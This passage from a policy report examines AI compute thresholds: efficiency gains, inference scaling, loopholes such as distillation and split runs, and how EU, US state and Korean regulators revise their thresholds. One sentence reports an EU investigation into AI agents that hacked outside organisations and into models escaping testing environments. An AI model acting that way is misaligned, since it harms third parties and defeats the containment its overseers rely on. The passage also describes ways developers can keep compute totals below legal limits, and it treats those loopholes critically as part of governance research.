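| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 32 hours, and nobody has published a model as good as GPT-4 that was trained with that little compute. A 60-fold rate may hold for a short time after a capability first appears, but probably not for three years.

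The lowest rate looks too slow. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and did worse on most tests. The compute needed to match GPT-4 had therefore fallen by a factor of at least 2.9 a year.

This evidence best fits a threefold to sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At those rates, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between about 5 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, or 27 to 216 times less. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, falls within that range. A developer could therefore use roughly the compute that now makes a model count as general-purpose to match a 2023 model that the AI Act would have presumed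 to pose systemic risk.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Since 2024, developers have put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning and inference rather than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. More inference compute lets the finished model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that its o1 model did better on a mathematics test with more of either kind of compute.

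Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, examined what this does to compute thresholds. Earlier studies had found that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if it uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute. The exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

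Many methods of using extra compute at inference stop helping beyond a certain point, though OpenAI's o3 kept improving over a 10,000-fold range. The gains are largest on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A company that uses 100 times more compute on each answer can also serve only 1% as many requests with the same chips. This protects against widespread use of such a model more than against use by one well-funded group for a few important tasks.

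Developers can also use inference during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through thousands of possible moves, learned to predict the result of the search without searching, and then repeated the process with its improved predictions. Within 72 hours it could beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models but stresses that this is uncertain. Much of this computation would count toward the EU and California thresholds, but the inference that customers use later would not.

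### Whether the leading models used less compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading model that used less training compute than its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. The table adds capability scores from Ho and colleagues and compute estimates from Epoch AI.

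| Model | Released | Estimated training compute, in FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, though it was probably trained with no more than an eighth of the compute. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5. A single score doesn't show differences between skills, and many of the tests favour mathematics and reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. But GPT-5's lead would be hard to explain if training compute still reliably predicted how the top models rank.

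If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26 FLOP. California adopted that threshold in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, so its law would not have covered what was arguably the best model in the world at the time. The EU's lower threshold probably would have covered it.

This may have been temporary. Leading developers have not published the figures needed for the same comparison of their 2026 models. Outside estimates put the largest of these models above 10^27 FLOP, which is well past every threshold in force and suggests that training compute was rising again.

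### What counts towards the total

A law that sets a compute threshold must also define which operations count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose rules for four techniques that can produce a capable model while keeping its official compute total low. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

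| Technique | Training compute it may save | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Not estimated | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 90% | Cover the student if the teacher is above the threshold, or apply a threshold ten times lower |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% | Apply a threshold of half or a fifth of the usual one |
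| Using far more inference than usual | About 99% for a thousandfold increase | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

The 15% figure is based on published training data, in which about 14.4% more compute reduced a model's error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. The rule would spare the thousands of people who make small changes to free models, and it counts repeated rounds of fine-tuning together so that developers gain nothing by splitting the work. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it mainly for the 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which did not mention fine-tuning. The EU and California already count a developer's own fine-tuning. The Commission's one-third rule for modified models determines who is responsible for the result, not which compute counts.

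Distillation is harder to define well. A threshold ten times lower assumes a saving of 90%, which is the top of the range. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best students saved 60%, so this threshold would cover many students weaker than the models it is meant for. Covering every student of a large teacher would avoid the estimate, but it would also cover small models. A team of six built Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and under this rule Orca's developer would have had the same duties as GPT-4's.

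The EU guidelines do not count the compute used to train the teacher. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, points out that a student below 10^25 FLOP can still fall into the systemic-risk class, because the Act also allows classification by test results and other criteria. Testing is probably a better solution for distillation than a formula, since it measures what the student learned.

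Inference compute is the hardest to count. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as if it had been trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times the usual inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb gives a similar result. But customers often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord objects that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas this rule would depend on how people use them. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would make the boundary less clear.

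Developers can also split a training run between stages or locations. The EU counts all the compute used to train a model, so splitting the run does not change the legal result, but it makes the total harder to check. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centres to verify a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A customer with smaller contracts at several data centres might not have reached that level at any of them. Export rules in the 1990s similarly rated each computer in a cluster separately. Ansari adds that regulators still rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical way to verify them.

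### The lower and upper bounds for AI

The 1995 Stanford study looked for a threshold of computing power above the level governments could no longer control and below the level a dangerous use required. The same test can be applied to AI, with freely downloadable models as the lower bound, because governments cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

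In December 2026, the best downloadable models were roughly three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lower bound is therefore roughly what the best public models could do in early September 2026. This bound is harder to express in FLOP, because a downloadable model may need much less compute than the model it matches. For example, in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, which needed only a third of the EU threshold's compute to train.

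The upper bound is the least compute used to train any model shown to have a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. No such figure appears to have been published. A developer could estimate one by training and testing a series of increasingly large models, but the estimate would soon be out of date. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it halves in less than five months. Barnett, who works at MIRI and proposes banning training runs above a threshold, accepts that the limit would have to fall whenever developers could train dangerous models with less compute than it allowed. He cites rates of decline of 3- to 60-fold a year but does not say where the limit should start.

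When a rule restricts models, the gap between the bounds has already closed for any dangerous capability that downloadable models have. A threshold low enough to restrict that capability would come too late to keep it from anyone. For a capability that no model has yet, a gap remains, but it may last only about three months after the first public model reaches that capability. Even when US presidents were revising the computer thresholds fastest, they took five months between one increase and the next. Lawmakers would therefore have to restrict such a capability before anyone had shown how much compute it requires.

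Because developers choose whether to release a model for download, an agreement that included the Chinese developers could stop the lower bound from rising. Governments lacked this option with workstations. Barnett's plan depends on such an agreement and also restricts research into more efficient training, since otherwise the upper bound would keep falling. The three-month lag is a rough overall estimate, and downloadable models could be further behind in a particular dangerous skill.

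A rule that only requires reports does not need a gap between the bounds. A government can learn something useful from a developer's safety tests even if people can download an equally capable model. The threshold only has to be low enough to cover the models the government wants to know about. By that standard, 10^25 FLOP still worked for the leading American models of 2025, but 10^26 was probably too high to cover GPT-5. Both thresholds were too high for R1. Governments lost little there, because DeepSeek published the model and described how it was trained. A more secretive developer using the same methods would not have had to tell them anything.

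## Attempts to revise the AI thresholds, 2025 to 2026

The lawmakers who set the AI thresholds expected them to become outdated, and gave officials the power to revise them or recommend revisions. By early December 2026, nobody had used these powers to change a threshold already in force. The European Commission came closest, and had been planning an update since at least July 2025.

### Who can change each number

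The Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. Under Article 51(3), as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, and the Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that it "must adjust" the number. But the Act does not define "necessary" or set a date for checking the threshold. By contrast, the Commission has to review its list of high-risk uses of AI every year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

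The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require changing the threshold, but does not specify whether either should raise or lower it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates the steps for a delegated act:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act.
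2. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months.
3. The act takes effect if neither objects, or earlier if both promise not to.

Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it, and either can withdraw the Commission's delegated power at any time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs grow about 1.5-fold in three months and 2.2-fold in six, so the procedure is fast enough to be useful.

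| Threshold | Who can change it | Time the steps take |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk, 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| EU guidelines, 10^23 | The Commission alone | Under three months for the first version, from consultation to publication |
| California, 10^26 | The state legislature | About a year for an ordinary bill |
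| New York, 10^26 | The state legislature | As long as a bill takes |
| South Korea, 10^26 | The president and cabinet, by decree | At least 40 days' public notice in most cases, plus drafting |

California's SB 53 is the only one of these laws with a firm date for reviewing its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the legal test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute or revenue thresholds over capability tests, because a developer cannot know a model's test results before training it.

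The department can only recommend changes. If it proposed a new number in January 2027 and the legislature passed a bill that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would grow that much before the change took effect. Still, the department has to review the number for its annual report, even when no company has complained.

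New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must report every year, but the threshold is in the statute. South Korea's government can change its threshold faster because it is in a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly.

### The EU effort

Before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, the Commission was already planning to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, a committee of national representatives.

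France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. France's Mistral was the only EU developer with a model above 10^25 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and no European model on the list was above 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore probably have freed every European developer from the systemic-risk duties. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

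In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on how to classify and test general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), their subjects included compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and whether a model's reach should count as a sign of systemic risk. One was the study by Erben, Negele and colleagues that reportedly favoured 10^26, so the Commission had a specific proposal from its own research service within three months of the first reports of its plan.

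An internal European Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first on the list. The Commission gave lower priority to criteria for designating models on grounds other than compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and national governments had urged it to.

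The EU then amended the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law makes 43 sets of changes to the Act, mostly to postpone or simplify duties, but none alters the threshold or the procedure for contesting it. It mentions Article 51(3) only where it restates the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. This was consistent with the Commission's preference a year earlier for keeping the threshold separate from its broader simplification of digital rules.

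Once enforcement began on 2 August, the Commission had more urgent problems than the compute threshold. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The dispute was over whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and changing the compute threshold would not settle it.

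The AI Board met again on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists technological developments, industrial strategy and national experience with the Act among the subjects it discussed, but not a new threshold. In early December the threshold was still 10^25, 16 months after the first reports of a planned update. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would have grown about 8.5-fold in that time, nearly offsetting a tenfold increase in the threshold had one been decided in July 2025. Known runs have grown more slowly.

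The Commission never started the legal procedure, so the procedure did not cause the delay. No deadline forced officials to act, as was also the case with the limit on satellite images of Israel.

The Commission had moved much faster with its guidelines. It opened a consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final version on 18 July. The final version raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold, as Orrick notes, and replaced a fixed threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Pinsent Masons gives that fixed threshold as a third of 10^22 FLOP. For a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B, the final limit is roughly 3,800 times higher. The Commission could make such large changes easily because the numbers were still drafts in a non-binding document, so no company had yet organised its compliance around them.

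### Designating a model without the threshold

One criterion for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP is whether it has a wide reach in the EU market, which officials presume if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not designated any model on grounds other than compute. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but that law concerns large online services, and the designation does not classify the models behind ChatGPT.

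The institutions that would support a designation are new. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 experts that had only recently held its first meeting. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The absence of designations is therefore weak evidence either way on whether dangerous models exist below the threshold.

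Article 52 of the AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. This resembles the list of supercomputers that the United States and Japan controlled in the 1980s, except that the Act's criteria are public. Officials still have to examine models one at a time.

### Raising the number

The simplest reform is to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, the number used in California and South Korea. Officials would have fewer models to supervise and would need no new measurements. If training compute grows fivefold a year, however, the change would postpone the same problem by only about 17 months.

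American presidents kept raising the export limits on computers to follow the market, without properly assessing what rival militaries could do with the faster machines. The AI threshold could likewise be raised without a proper assessment of what the newly exempt models can do. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP indicates how much work the regulator has, but not what a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can do.

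A threshold of 10^26 might also have excluded GPT-5. The Commission would then have had to gather evidence and designate the model on its own initiative, whereas under the current threshold the developer has to notify the Commission.

In 2024 the European Commission also raised the possibility of adding thresholds as well as changing the existing one. A lower threshold could trigger simple reports, and a higher one could trigger the expensive duties. The 1998 procedure for computer exports worked this way while its notice threshold was below its licence threshold. But Article 51(3) only lets the Commission change how it classifies models, so lighter duties for some systemic-risk models would probably require a new law.

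### Relative thresholds and the diffusion rule

A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, suits the EU's legal test, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. Kumar and Manning expected such a threshold to cover a fairly steady number of new models each year.

Regulators could soften the jumps that a single very large model causes by calculating the threshold once a year and publishing it in advance, as the Federal Trade Commission does with its merger threshold. They would still need the largest model's compute figure, which the developer may keep secret. The European Commission can demand this information from companies that offer models in the EU, but it would have to trust or verify the answer.

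The US diffusion rule of January 2025 contained a different kind of relative threshold. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The requirement did not apply to a closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the limit would have risen as open models improved, without anyone choosing a new number.

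This exemption followed the same reasoning as foreign availability, that controlling an export achieves little if the buyer can download something better. It was never tested. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, Epoch had not identified any open model above 10^26, so the limit had not yet risen.

If the rule had survived, officials would have had to decide what "less powerful" meant. Downloadable models were about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026, so comparing capabilities would have ended controls on most closed models within months of release. Comparing training compute could have kept controls on many of them, because open developers such as DeepSeek have matched leading models with much less compute. Officials would also have had to identify the best open model regularly. NOAA failed at a similar task for about eight years under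 the satellite law, although public rankings make it easier to compare AI models than to survey the market for satellite images.

A limit tied to open models makes sense for export controls but not for safety duties. A closed model can still help someone attack a computer network even if a downloadable model has the same ability. Safety duties can still reduce harm because the closed model's developer can monitor its users and block some of them.

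### Capability tests

Regulators could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping with biological weapons. This addresses metric drift, because a small model trained with good methods would face the same test as a large one. President Trump's June 2026 order applies this approach to cyber capabilities through classified tests.

The closest precedent is NIST's decision to retire Triple DES early because of a weakness that key length did not measure. That decision worked because NIST had specialists who could judge the evidence, and because the cipher was public and anyone could study it. By contrast, many AI models are secret, and experts disagree more about what a test result means for a model than for a cipher.

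Testing also needs staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 employees when enforcement began. Epoch had counted 33 models above the threshold a year earlier, so the unit had about one employee per known model, not counting newer releases. The unit can rely partly on tests by developers and outside experts, but someone must check those tests. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

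Officials would also have to agree on the tests. The EU has been slow to produce technical standards for AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for high-risk systems and published the first harmonised standard in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It could use less formal tests in the meantime, and the AI Act already allows it to add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

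The timing of tests is a harder problem to solve. A rule based on a compute threshold can require a developer to protect a model from theft during training, but a test on the finished model comes too late for that. Developers can test partly trained versions, but another rule would still be needed to determine who must start testing.

### Spending and revenue

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend a very large sum on AI research and development, instead of regulating individual models. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally. A rule for single models can miss these activities. Total spending also covers reinforcement learning and experiments,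 which a count of one model's training compute may leave out.

This approach has practical advantages. Companies already keep audited accounts, and a developer cannot easily escape the rule by splitting a training run or distilling a large model into a small one. The rule would also exempt a university that trains one model above the compute threshold.

California's $500 million revenue test works similarly, but revenue is a weaker measure than spending. A young company with large investors, such as Inflection, can afford to train a leading model long before it has many customers, so a spending test would cover it earlier.

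Money thresholds also become outdated unless lawmakers index them, and SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation. At 3% inflation, the threshold's real value would halve in about 23 years. That is slow compared with the growth of training compute, but AI spending may grow much faster than prices.

Spending also stops being a reliable measure of capability as training gets cheaper. A threshold based on company spending would miss a small group that used distillation or other efficient methods to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore better suited to rules about how the largest companies manage risk than to a rule meant to find every dangerous model.

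Lawmakers would have to define the company carefully, because a developer might rent computing power from a partner, share research with a parent company or put a project in a separate subsidiary. Zalando's dispute over its user numbers shows that a simple threshold can lead to a long argument about what to count.

### Combining the tests

Lawmakers can require both of two conditions, as California does for its heavier duties, or apply the rule when either is met, as the EU does with compute and designation.

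Requiring both conditions makes a rule less likely to cover companies it shouldn't, but it also gives companies two ways to avoid the rule. Nvidia avoided the two-part American chip rule of October 2022 by reducing only its chips' transfer rate. California's two-part test has a similar weakness, because a company with little revenue avoids the heavier duties however capable its model is.

If either condition can trigger the rule, it misses fewer models it should cover but includes more harmless ones. The density test that BIS added in 2023 similarly made the speed limit harder to escape but helped bring some ordinary processors under the rule.

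A company could be required to notify the regulator if it trains a model above a low compute threshold or if the company itself is above a spending threshold. Tests could then determine which models need stronger protection. This would use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest, while also covering large companies that get good results from small training runs. It would still miss a small, secretive developer below both thresholds, and officials would have to keep two numbers up to date instead of one.

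### The case against frequent revision

Companies plan large training runs months in advance. If officials lowered the threshold halfway through a run, the developer could need new tests and stronger security. Bertuzzi described the EU update as a test of whether rules can both adapt to the market and stay predictable. A transition period would help developers, but the outdated threshold could then apply to new models for several more months.

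The Commission also had a reason to wait in 2026. It gained its enforcement powers only in August, and the first notifications and disputes will show which models the threshold covers unnecessarily. A year of this evidence might lead to a better number than forecasts made in 2025. But the British government made a similar argument for renewing the Motor Car Act in 1907, and kept renewing it until 1930. Waiting is more convincing when officials announce what evidence they are waiting for and when they will decide.

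Every review also gives companies and governments a chance to lobby. In 2001, American computer makers asked for a higher export limit, and officials raised it based on a sales forecast that proved wrong. France and Germany have pressed for a higher AI threshold to help local companies. The people who might be harmed by a model just below the new threshold are harder to organise, because nobody knows who they are.

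This imbalance can produce thresholds that only rise. The US raised its computer limits seven times between 1994 and 2002 and never lowered them. But regulators sometimes lower a threshold. Britain reduced its weight limit for drones, and the US Treasury cut the cash-reporting threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. In both cases, the agency wanted to cover more people and had its own evidence or enforcement goal. An AI regulator that relied on companies to tell it when its threshold was wrong would mostly hear that the threshold was too low.

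Fixed review dates let regulators prepare evidence on whether a threshold is too low or too high before the lobbying starts, though they do not remove this pressure. California's first report will be an early example. The Department of Technology could recommend raising the 10^26 threshold because leading developers now routinely exceed it, or lowering it because GPT-5 may have been below it.
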